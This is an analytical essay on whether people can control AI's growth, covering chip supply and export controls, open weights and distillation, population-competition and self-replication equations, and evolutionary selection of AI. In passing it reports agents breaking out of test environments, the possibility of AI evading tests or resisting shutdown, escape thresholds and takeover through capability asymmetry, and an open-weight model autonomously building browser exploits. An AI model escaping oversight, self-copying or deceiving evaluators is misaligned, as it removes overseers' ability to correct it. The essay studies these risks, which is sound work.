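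Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Even a leading developer may own little of the compute it uses. OpenAI rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These suppliers could physically cut off OpenAI's access, whether or not their contracts allow it.

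Chips are also physical objects, so an inspector can count them, which nobody can do with copies of a weights file. A factory has to make each chip, and a truck or plane has to deliver it. A large data centre also needs a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, Bogaart and colleagues report. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Export controls are unlikely to be the only reason for the gap, but a comparable gap in who has model files would be hard to maintain.

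Some chips get past the controls. Smugglers appear to have moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to trade data reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is small compared with the world's annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI describes as approaching $1 trillion.

A limit on chips also has to cover more than raw processing speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that raw processing speed grew only 2.6-fold while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. A cap on raw speed alone would therefore have let the AI population grow by a further factor of about 1.8 in a year.

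A freeze on new chips also wouldn't immediately restrain the leading developers. Most AI compute still belongs to other users, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's supply. They could keep expanding for a while by buying a larger share of the existing stock.

So far, governments have used this control mostly to decide where chips go. The number of chips depends on what customers and investors will pay for and how quickly factories can produce them. For example, Broadcom, which makes Google's custom chips for it, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That was twice as much as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Many people had to agree to that increase, but they could do so without deciding how many AI instances the world should have.

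### Retiring and shutting down models

Most instances end within minutes or hours because they finish their task. The removal rate is therefore very high, but it is a poor guide to whether the population is growing. The decision to retire a whole model matters more, because nobody can start new instances of it afterward.

A company can easily retire a model whose weights it has kept private by no longer accepting requests for it. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, so it can bring a retired model back. Companies don't have to announce when they retire models they use only internally.

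Retiring a model rarely makes the AI population smaller, because its chips go to a successor. The population falls only if chips sit idle or are used for something other than AI. In 2026 companies had little reason to let that happen. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice.

### Open weights and distillation

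Developers can shut down a model only while they control its weights. Once they publish the weights, anyone with enough compute can copy, alter and run the model, and the developers can't recall the copies. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

Open-weight models are now capable enough that being unable to recall them matters. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at about $1,000 each, but could not do the same to Google's Chrome. If a company found that its private model could do this, it could withdraw the model or block such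 requests. The developer of GLM 5.3 can improve the next version, but it can't disable copies that other people already have.

Open weights do not make premise 2 false, because people still decide to run each of those copies, but they change which people decide. Once the developer publishes the weights, each holder can run more copies without asking the others. Compute limits how many, since a capable model may need several processors costing tens of thousands of dollars apiece. A cloud company can refuse to rent out those processors if it knows what the customer is running.

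Distillation is another way to get around the developer. A company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever obtaining the stronger model's weights. The new model may therefore belong to a different lineage, even though much of its ability came from the stronger one.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported that distillation could weaken the chip controls, because it lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute.

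It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they can't show how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

An American developer can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, limiting requests or hiding a model's intermediate reasoning. But it can't prevent distillation completely while selling answers to the public, because those answers are the training material. If the company that distils a model then publishes the weights of its own model, the original developer has neither approved the new model nor any way to shut down its copies.

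### Commitments that make stopping expensive

Even the decisions that developers still control may be hard to change. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company's securities filing disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Covering them would take about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

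Anthropic had a financial reason to make such commitments, because compute cost it significantly more under short-term contracts than under multi-year deals. It blamed its loss mainly on the short-term contracts. Long commitments make each instance cheaper but make changing plans more expensive. A developer that has promised to pay for chips for years needs customers to use them.

The contracts don't oblige Anthropic to run any particular number of instances. It could leave chips idle or devote them to safety research, provided it could still pay. And if it gave up its data centres, the owners would probably rent them to somebody else. One company's retreat would then change which models run on the chips without reducing the total. (Competition also gives each developer a reason not to be the one that retreats.)

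The commitments rest on forecasts of demand, which could be wrong. Li and Bye calculated that the chips produced through 2027 would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold every year. If revenue falls short, investors may slow the growth of AI for reasons unrelated to safety. That would be human control over AI's rate of increase, though not the kind that the objection to the Neanderthal comparison refers to.

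### How much of AI development AI now does

AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which is another reason to doubt that people are free to decide. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, using interviews with about 15 employees and internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

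The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The outside investigation was unusually thorough, but the public can't check most of the reasoning and has to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

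Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour, L, and from compute for experiments, E. In her simple model the two matter equally:

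rate of discovery ∝ √(L × E)

With E fixed, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates roughly four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. She raises this to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but this gives her estimate only limited support because people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

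Cotra's model also implies that people could slow AI research considerably by holding back chips, even with no human researchers left. If L rises a hundredfold while E stays fixed, discovery speeds up only tenfold. Holding back chips wouldn't stop the research, though, and nobody has tested the model's square-root assumption at such extremes.

AI can do most of the work without deciding what work to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models did less well on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical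 arguments. Humans therefore still have a large part in choosing research directions, and executives still approve the training runs. But they have less time to notice mistakes, and they increasingly rely on AI's work to find them.

### How reliance on AI could erode human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Companies have served people partly because they needed workers and customers, and states partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of the work, companies and states will need people less and be under less pressure to look after them.

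Suppose a government that once drew most of its revenue from taxes on wages now draws it from AI companies. It has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to avoid upsetting the companies. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them earn more. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another in this way. This can happen without anyone deciding to reduce that influence.

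Applied to compute, the argument is that officials could keep the legal power to limit chips, which would leave Premise 2 formally true, but find that power steadily harder to use. Their budget, their army and their advisers' analysis might all depend on the systems they were thinking of restricting.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario, and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is serious because AI depends on chip factories, electricity, investors and enforceable contracts, which a society in serious disorder might stop providing. But people could also lose influence while all of these kept working, as citizens of some prosperous autocracies have, so the objection applies best to versions of the argument in which society falls apart.

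The argument is also about a trend, and nobody has measured how far it has gone. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still prevent the outcome through international coordination, regulation and much more research, all of which depend on people still having the power to act.

### Whether costly control is still control

The natural reply is that a company still has control if it could stop its models but continues because it prefers the revenue. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very pessimistic about the pace of AI research, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

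For private models, the reply is right about the present. If Anthropic's management ordered its engineers to stop every instance of Claude on the company's servers, they could do it. Each day without revenue would cost about $185 million at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion a quarter. With no revenue and unchanged expenses, that money would last about two years. It would probably run out sooner, because spending commitments would come due and lenders might withdraw. Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of weeks or months, but it probably could not survive a permanent stop as an independent company.

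OpenAI had every technical means to retire GPT-4o, but opposition from users delayed it. In August 2025 the company removed the model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after most of the opposition had gone. By its own account, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This was a minor decision, with a successor ready to use the chips.

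How much people would lose by stopping AI therefore bears mainly on premise 4, whether they will use their control in time, and does not refute premise 2. This holds only up to a point. Valens had the authority to refuse the Goths, but perhaps not enough troops on the Danube to keep them out. A government's right to switch off AI would be about as weak as his if hospitals, power grids and armies depended on AI so heavily that switching it off would kill many people. No country had reached that point in late 2026. But the losses from stopping grow as more institutions rely on AI, so people who delay a decision to avoid them may face larger ones later.

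No one is in a position to order all copies of an open-weight model withdrawn, so cost alone doesn't explain why such models are hard to control. The developer of GLM 5.3 could still fail to withdraw it, however much it spent. Anyone who wanted to reduce the number of copies would have to find the people running them or go to the companies that own the chips.

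## Which quantity people must control to prevent replacement

Premise 3 holds that whoever sets a newcomer's rate of increase can prevent it from replacing the incumbent. In the competition equations, whether this is true depends on what "rate of increase" means. Slowing AI's growth only delays the outcome. To change it, people have to limit how large the AI population can become or remove instances fast enough.

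### Slower growth or a lower ceiling

In an invented example, the human carrying capacity is 100, in any convenient unit. The competition coefficient is 1 for AI's effect on people and 0.5 for people's effect on AI.

A small AI population can spread among 100 units of people only if AI's carrying capacity exceeds 50, the room those people occupy (0.5 × 100). A small human population can recover among AI at its carrying capacity only if that capacity is below 100.

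| AI's carrying capacity | Can a little AI spread among people? | Can a few people recover among AI? | Where the populations settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Yes | No | 200 AI, no people |
| 80 | Yes | Yes | 60 AI, 40 people |
| 40 | No | Yes | No AI, 100 people |

If AI's capacity is 80, people and AI coexist, but the human population still falls by 60%. To keep it at 100, people would have to hold AI's capacity to 50 or less.

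AI's growth rate, r, does not affect any of these results. Suppose AI's capacity is 200. While AI is rare, people take up 50 units of that capacity, so AI grows at three-quarters of its full rate. If r is 1 a year, AI multiplies a thousandfold in about 9 years. If people cut r to 0.1, the same growth takes about 92 years, but AI still ends up at 200 and people at zero. The extra 83 years help only if people use them to change something other than r.

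This result assumes that people can lower r without lowering K, the carrying capacity. Mallet (2012) argues in *The struggle for existence* that the textbook equation has misled ecologists on this point. In an older version, a population grows at the rate r − αN per member, where α measures how strongly crowding slows growth. It stops growing at N = r/α, so halving r also halves the final population. Mallet cites an analysis of 128 studies of toxic chemicals in which the carrying capacities of aquatic species fell almost in proportion to their growth rates, though with a lot of scatter.

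The version that fits AI depends on how people slow its growth. If a government approves data centres at half the usual pace but never refuses one, AI grows more slowly towards the same ceiling. A permanent tax on every running instance would lower the ceiling too, because owners would shut down instances that earned less than they cost to run.

### Removing instances

Now suppose people shut down AI instances at a rate h, measured as a share of the current population per year. With no people competing for room, the AI population stops growing when new instances only just replace the ones removed:

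r × (1 − N/K) = h, so N = K × (1 − h/r)

Removal therefore lowers AI's effective carrying capacity to K(1 − h/r), and the two tests in the table apply to that value. With K = 200 and r = 1 a year, a removal rate of 0.6 lowers the effective capacity to 80, and the populations coexist. If the rate is above 0.75, the capacity falls below 50 and AI dies out. If the rate is below 0.5, the capacity stays above 100 and people die out despite the shutdowns.

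The growth rate matters again because removed instances leave room that new ones can fill. Mallet explains the formula with birds that compete for nest boxes. Each young bird tries one box at random and dies if the box is occupied. Because deaths keep emptying boxes, some are always vacant. In the AI version, the boxes are places on chips, and h/r is the share of places that are empty. If r doubles to 2 and the removal rate stays at 0.6, only 30% of the places are empty instead of 60%. AI's effective capacity rises to 140, and it replaces people again. To prevent that, people would have to remove instances twice as fast.

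This is a serious problem for AI because software can start a new instance in seconds. If r were 100 a year, a removal rate of 0.6 would lower the effective capacity only from 200 to 198.8. Shutting down instances achieves very little if their operators can restart them on the same chips. Taking away the chips works for any r because it lowers K itself.

Mallet thinks culling lowers the level a population reaches, because a population's size always reflects a balance between births and deaths. Farmers who regularly spray insecticide do keep pest numbers down, at least until the pests evolve resistance. According to Mallet, the ecologist Ginzburg argued in 1992 that the formula must be wrong, since culling should only delay a population's rise to its usual level.

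Laboratory evidence also suggests that removal makes growth rates matter. For *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* (2019), Abreu, Friedman and colleagues grew five species of soil bacteria in pairs and discarded part of each culture every day. When they discarded the least, the slower-growing species eliminated the faster one in seven of the ten pairs, and the two species coexisted in the other three. As they discarded more, the faster growers gained the advantage. For example, *Pseudomonas veronii*, the slowest of the five, eliminated *Enterobacter aerogenes* at the lowest discard rate, coexisted with it at intermediate rates and disappeared at high ones.

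The extra deaths in that experiment fell on both species, whereas h applies only to AI. This difference matters for measures that would also hurt people, such as cutting off electricity to a whole region. When AI's capacity is 80, both populations survive without such a measure. Suppose people can increase by at most 4% a year, AI's r is still 1, and a disaster adds a death rate of 2% a year to both populations. The effective human capacity falls from 100 to 50, while AI's falls only from 80 to 78.4. AI now replaces people, because the slower-growing population recovers less easily from the same losses.

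The larger AI's advantage is, the more removal people need. In the example, they survive only if h exceeds r × (1 − 100/K). If r is 1, that threshold is about 0.01 when AI's capacity, K, is 101, but 0.9 when it is 1,000. Braverman and Ilmer (2019), in *On the interplay of harvesting and various diffusion strategies*, studied competitors that differ only in how they spread through their habitat. When one would otherwise eliminate the other, even slight culling of the winner saves the loser. People could rely on such light culling only if AI's advantage were equally slight.

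Enough culling can eliminate either of two species, but *Trimming to Coexistence* (Braverman and Lawson, 2025) describes preserving both as much more complicated. The paper presents a culling policy, matched to how each species spreads through its habitat, that guarantees coexistence in its model. It also shows that both species can still survive if the culling departs somewhat from that policy. Location could matter for AI too, since removing it at the same rate everywhere might eliminate it from some industries or countries while barely affecting others.

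### When refusing permission stops working

The competition equations don't distinguish instances that people authorise from instances that AI systems create without permission. The earlier equation for newcomers such as the Goths does. With A now standing for the number of AI instances, it reads:

dA/dt = u + sA − dA

Here u is permitted growth, s is self-sustained growth per instance and d is the removal rate, all per year. If s is smaller than d, the population settles where permitted growth makes up for the net loss:

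A = u / (d − s)

Suppose people authorise 100,000 instances a year and d is 1, so that an instance lasts a year on average.

| Self-sustained growth, s | Population if people keep authorising 100,000 a year | Population after people stop authorising any |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Settles at 100,000 | Halves about every 8 months |
| 0.5 | Settles at 200,000 | Halves about every 17 months |
| 0.9 | Settles at 1,000,000 | Halves about every 7 years |
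| 1.1 | Never settles | Grows about 10% a year |

The threshold is s = d. When s is less than d, people can end the AI population by refusing permission, though this would take a long time if s is close to d. When s is greater than d, the population grows even if u is zero, so people have to lower s or raise d to stop it.

It would be hard to tell from early numbers whether a population was above or below the threshold. Starting from zero, a population with s = 0.9 reaches about 95,000 after one year, and one with s = 1.1 reaches about 105,000. After 30 years, the first has reached 950,000 and the second 19 million.

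Those slow changes come from assuming that instances last a year, when most real ones last minutes or hours. If an average instance lasted an hour and made 1.1 copies of itself in that time, the population would double about every seven hours until it ran out of compute. The threshold would be the same, but people would have almost no time to notice that AI had crossed it.

As the AI population grows, the instances people authorise also become a smaller share of new instances, unless people authorise more. Lo and Zhao describe a similar dilution, in which more and more instances share a limited supply of human support.

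### The comparison with imported infections

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for diseases that travellers bring into a country. An imported case corresponds to a permitted instance, and a local infection to an unauthorised copy. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects, and it corresponds to s/d, the number of copies an instance makes before it ends. If R is below 1, each imported case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself.

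*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* (Piri, Karami and colleagues, 2019) reports 759 measles cases from 2014 to 2016, of which 157 came from abroad. That is nearly five cases in total for every imported one, which implies an R of 0.79. Two other methods gave 0.83 and 0.76. If s/d were 0.79, the AI population in the example would settle at about 480,000. *A sticky situation* puts R at about 0.04 on average for malaria in countries that have eliminated it, or one local case for every 25 imported ones.

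People could use a calculation like the Iranian one to estimate how far they are from the threshold. In a steady population, s/d equals the share of new instances that nobody authorised, so it would be 0.9 if nine out of ten were unauthorised. But the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well people could trace where new instances came from. Investigators never found the source of 29 of Iran's 153 measles outbreaks, and the owner of an unauthorised AI copy might be hiding it.

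*How absolute is zero?* (Cohen, Moonen and colleagues, 2010) proposes separate names for malaria on either side of the threshold, because the two conditions can look alike. In "controlled low-endemic malaria", there are few cases, but local transmission would continue even if no more infected travellers arrived. In "controlled non-endemic malaria", local cases still occur, but only because infected travellers keep starting new chains of infection.

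The removal rate can also hide how close a population is to growing. *Using observed incidence to calibrate the transmission level of a mathematical model* identifies districts where malaria would spread by itself without treatment, but current treatment holds R below 1. The AI equivalent is a population with s = 1.1 that is kept from growing only because people hold d at 1.2. If people let d fall to 1, the population would start to grow even though the AI systems had not changed.

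An average can be misleading too. *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*, a study of malaria in El Salvador, estimates that average R had to fall to 0.22 before any single case had less than a 5% chance of having an R above 1. For AI, suppose d is 1, 99% of instances have an s of 0.2, and the other 1% belong to a lineage with an s of 1.1. The average s is about 0.21, but the small lineage still grows and eventually outnumbers the rest. People therefore have to keep every lineage below the threshold.

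Staying below the threshold doesn't rule out replacement, though, because people can authorise their own replacement. In the units of the competition example, suppose s is 0, d is 1 and people authorise 120 units of AI a year. AI settles at 120, which is more than the human capacity of 100, and people die out even though no AI system copied itself without permission. Below the threshold, people can still reverse the growth by refusing permission, but to prevent replacement they have to refuse it before AI takes up too much of their room.

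### The cost of waiting

If the AI population doubles every six months, it grows eightfold during an 18-month wait. If it doubles every nine months, as the computing power added each quarter has done since 2024, it grows fourfold. In general, a population that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a wait of T months.

Suppose people have 100 units of room, and AI takes up 10 of them when somebody first proposes a freeze. A freeze then would leave people 90 units. Eighteen months later, AI takes up 80, and a freeze would leave people only 20. To undo the delay, people would have to remove seven of every eight AI instances. Even if they could halve the AI population every six months, this would take another 18 months.

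Waiting can also make removal impossible if people can shut down only a fixed number of instances a year. A population of 100,000 that doubles every six months is initially adding instances at a rate of about 139,000 a year, which a team that can shut down 500,000 a year could easily reverse. The team has to start within about 11 months, before the population passes 361,000 and begins adding instances faster than the team can remove them. If the team waits 18 months, there are 800,000 instances, and the population is growing at a rate of 1.1 million a year, more than twice what the team can remove.

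Braverman and Lawson describe similar findings about invasive species. In one model, a worthless species invades the habitat of a commercially valuable one. Harvesting both can keep the valuable species at a sustainable level, but only if the harvesting starts early. Once an invader occupies a large area, eliminating it by harvesting may be too expensive or impossible.

People could not safely wait for their own numbers to fall before acting. In the competition equations, the human growth rate also limits how fast the human population shrinks. Suppose that rate is 2% a year and AI grows from 10 units to 100 by doubling every six months. By the time AI reaches 100 units and has taken up all the room people had, the human population has fallen by only about 1%.

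### What the equations leave out

These models count every instance as equal, but instances differ greatly in what they can do. One way to represent a more capable AI is to raise its competition coefficient. In the coexistence example, AI's carrying capacity is 80 and each unit of AI takes up one unit of people's room. If more capable AI raises that to 1.3 units, a full AI population takes up 104 and people die out, even though AI's carrying capacity is still 80. A limit on the number of instances therefore protects people only if they also limit how much each instance takes. They could lower the coefficient by reserving land, energy or income that AI systems cannot use.

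Capability also affects bargaining. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) says human leverage over AI comes from AI's dependence on what people supply and from the losses people can impose if bargaining fails. The paper argues that a relationship based on exchange will not last as AI becomes far more capable than people. If that is right, a small AI population could gain control of decisions about its own size, much as roughly a thousand Mamluks gained control of Egypt. The competition and permission equations have no variable for that kind of power.

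The equations also ignore chance, which matters most when populations are small. Chotibut and Nelson (2018), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Fluctuating Population Sizes and Strong Mutualism*, add random births and deaths to the competition model. Adding them to the permission model shows why a few failed escapes are weak evidence of safety. If s is 1.1 and d is 1, the probability that a single escaped instance and all its copies die out is d/s, or 91%, because the first few may end before they copy themselves. Ten independent escapes would all fail 39% of the time, even with AI already above the threshold.

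Finally, neither model includes deliberate attacks. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, add them to the competition equations. One population chooses how aggressively to attack the other, and both suffer losses in proportion to the attackers' numbers and aggression. The attackers can then wipe out a rival that uses resources exactly as well as they do, which would not happen through ordinary competition alone. Whether they succeed depends on their strategy, the damage they suffer in return and both populations' starting sizes, and from some starting sizes no strategy lets them win. Affili and colleagues derived the model from first principles because reliable data on civil wars are scarce, so it can show that starting numbers matter in a conflict, but not how many AI systems would be too many.

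## Whether AI is bred like livestock or could evolve on its own

The models so far treat each lineage's traits as fixed and include only human limits on the number of instances. But AI systems change from one version to the next. If people unknowingly make more copies of the versions that deceive them or resist being shut down, AI could become harder to control even if people approve every copy.

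### The argument that selection will make AI selfish

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together produce natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more offspring because of their differences, and offspring resemble their parents. The conditions don't require genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet them. Companies give their agents different goals and rules, so the agents vary. Companies also run more copies of whatever works best. Developers build new systems from old ones and copy their rivals' designs, so traits carry over.

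Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish individuals, which for AI means systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. For example, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would help it. Its owner's rivals then have a reason to adopt a similar agent, and the trait spreads without anyone wanting dishonest agents in general.

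How far it spreads depends on what developers do about it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology. In words, it reads:

change in a trait's average = effect of selection + average change between parents and offspring

Suppose half of all agents break rules, and each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies per cycle while each rule-follower leaves 1. Selection alone raises the rule-breakers' share from 50% to 54.5% in one cycle. If developers retrain one in ten of the rule-breakers' copies to follow the rules, the share instead falls to 49.1% and eventually settles at 40%. Developers would have to retrain at least one in six of those copies to eliminate rule-breaking. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if selection for selfishness outpaces people's efforts to correct it.

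He expects it to, partly because AI generations could become so short that millions of them might fit into one human lifetime. At Lo and Zhao's three months to a year per generation, only 10 to 40 generations fit into a decade.

### Breeders and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, while Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet people bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient by killing the ones that attacked them or keeping those dogs from breeding.

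Breeding for docility can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began a project in which researchers let only the tamest silver foxes breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth, 35% did.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development differs from textbook evolution, in which offspring inherit from one or two parents and change a little at a time. AI developers borrow from many rival systems and redesign large parts at once. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

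Their test for domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. Even house cats fail it, because most choose their own mates. An animal that passes can still be dangerous, and they cite the American Bully XL, a dog that people bred for aggression and that sometimes endangers its owners. Calling AI domesticated therefore only restates premise 2.

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would expect selection to produce the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. They add that such systems might not evolve blindly, since a capable system could plan its own successors. That would remove one reason to expect selfishness, but it doesn't suggest that the system would plan for people's benefit.

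*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* emphasises reproduction even more, arguing that computers cannot replace humans unless they replicate entirely without human intervention. The permission equation gives a counterexample, because people can authorise enough AI to displace themselves.

### Whether intelligence undoes control

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. These correspond closely to domestication and to animals going feral.

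One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some programs soon evolved into parasites that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. The paper also describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that produces modified versions of itself, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry is right about that system when he replies, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce.

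But Müller and his co-authors think that breeding can go wrong too. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which didn't help the animals escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping. People control livestock largely because people are cleverer, and AI developers are working to make AI as clever as people.

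Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Engineers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He concludes that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that someone has to program it or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess comparison shows that a machine can become superhuman at a difficult task without acquiring ambitions. But Boudry's answer doesn't address the objection, which was about what AI will be able to do rather than what it will want. A chess program can only choose moves, and playing well doesn't help it prevent someone from shutting it down. Developers select AI agents for writing code, finding security flaws and finishing long tasks without help, and these abilities would help an agent escape. An agent wouldn't need a drive to dominate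 either, since some have already broken out of test environments while pursuing tasks that people gave them.

Selection for one trait can also change another that nobody chose. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, each agent earned 100 credits per answer, right or wrong, and paid one credit for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. Whenever an agent used up its initial 1,000 credits, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were an altered version of a successful agent's.

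The agents initially used about 309 tokens per problem. At that rate, an agent lost 209 credits a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because agents that don't write out their working make more mistakes. The surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory". In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%. This rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions did not by itself cause the fall in accuracy.

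The agents didn't know the rules and got no feedback, so they could not have planned this. The experimenters controlled every replacement, which makes the experiment a case of domestication by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, and accuracy collapsed anyway. But a customer who checked the sums would have noticed, and paying for accuracy prevented the problem. The experiment is therefore most worrying for traits that buyers can't easily check, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when unobserved.

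### Selection by many users

Müller and his co-authors also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When a model's weights are open, hobbyists, customers and competitors all copy and alter it. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for holding users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

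Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. Dogs became more varied because their owners wanted different things, and he thinks varied demands on AI would likewise make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, much as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive.

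He is right that this selection isn't blind, but it can still produce results that nobody intended. Darwin described an intermediate kind, "unconscious selection", in which people keep their best animals with no plan for the breed. Most AI users select agents this way, keeping those that get the job done and dropping those that don't.

The variety of dogs is only partly reassuring too. Dog owners wanted herders, hunters and companions, but nearly all of them wanted an animal that could live among people. AI users also want many different things, but if most of them prefer agents that need less supervision, their separate choices push AI in the same direction. (Competition between developers may add to that push.)

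### Judging AI by its behaviour

Breeders select on what they can observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, a response to published criticism, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to evaluate complex AI the same way, by its behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one task in a million. A test of 100,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks daily, it would fail about ten times a day.

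Boudry and Friederich considered a similar worry, that engineers don't understand what goes on inside their models. They point out that breeders worked successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties. In 1970, for example, American growers had to stop growing the Lenape, a potato bred for making crisps, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Unlike a potato, which is equally poisonous in the laboratory and on the plate, a capable AI may behave differently when it recognises a test.

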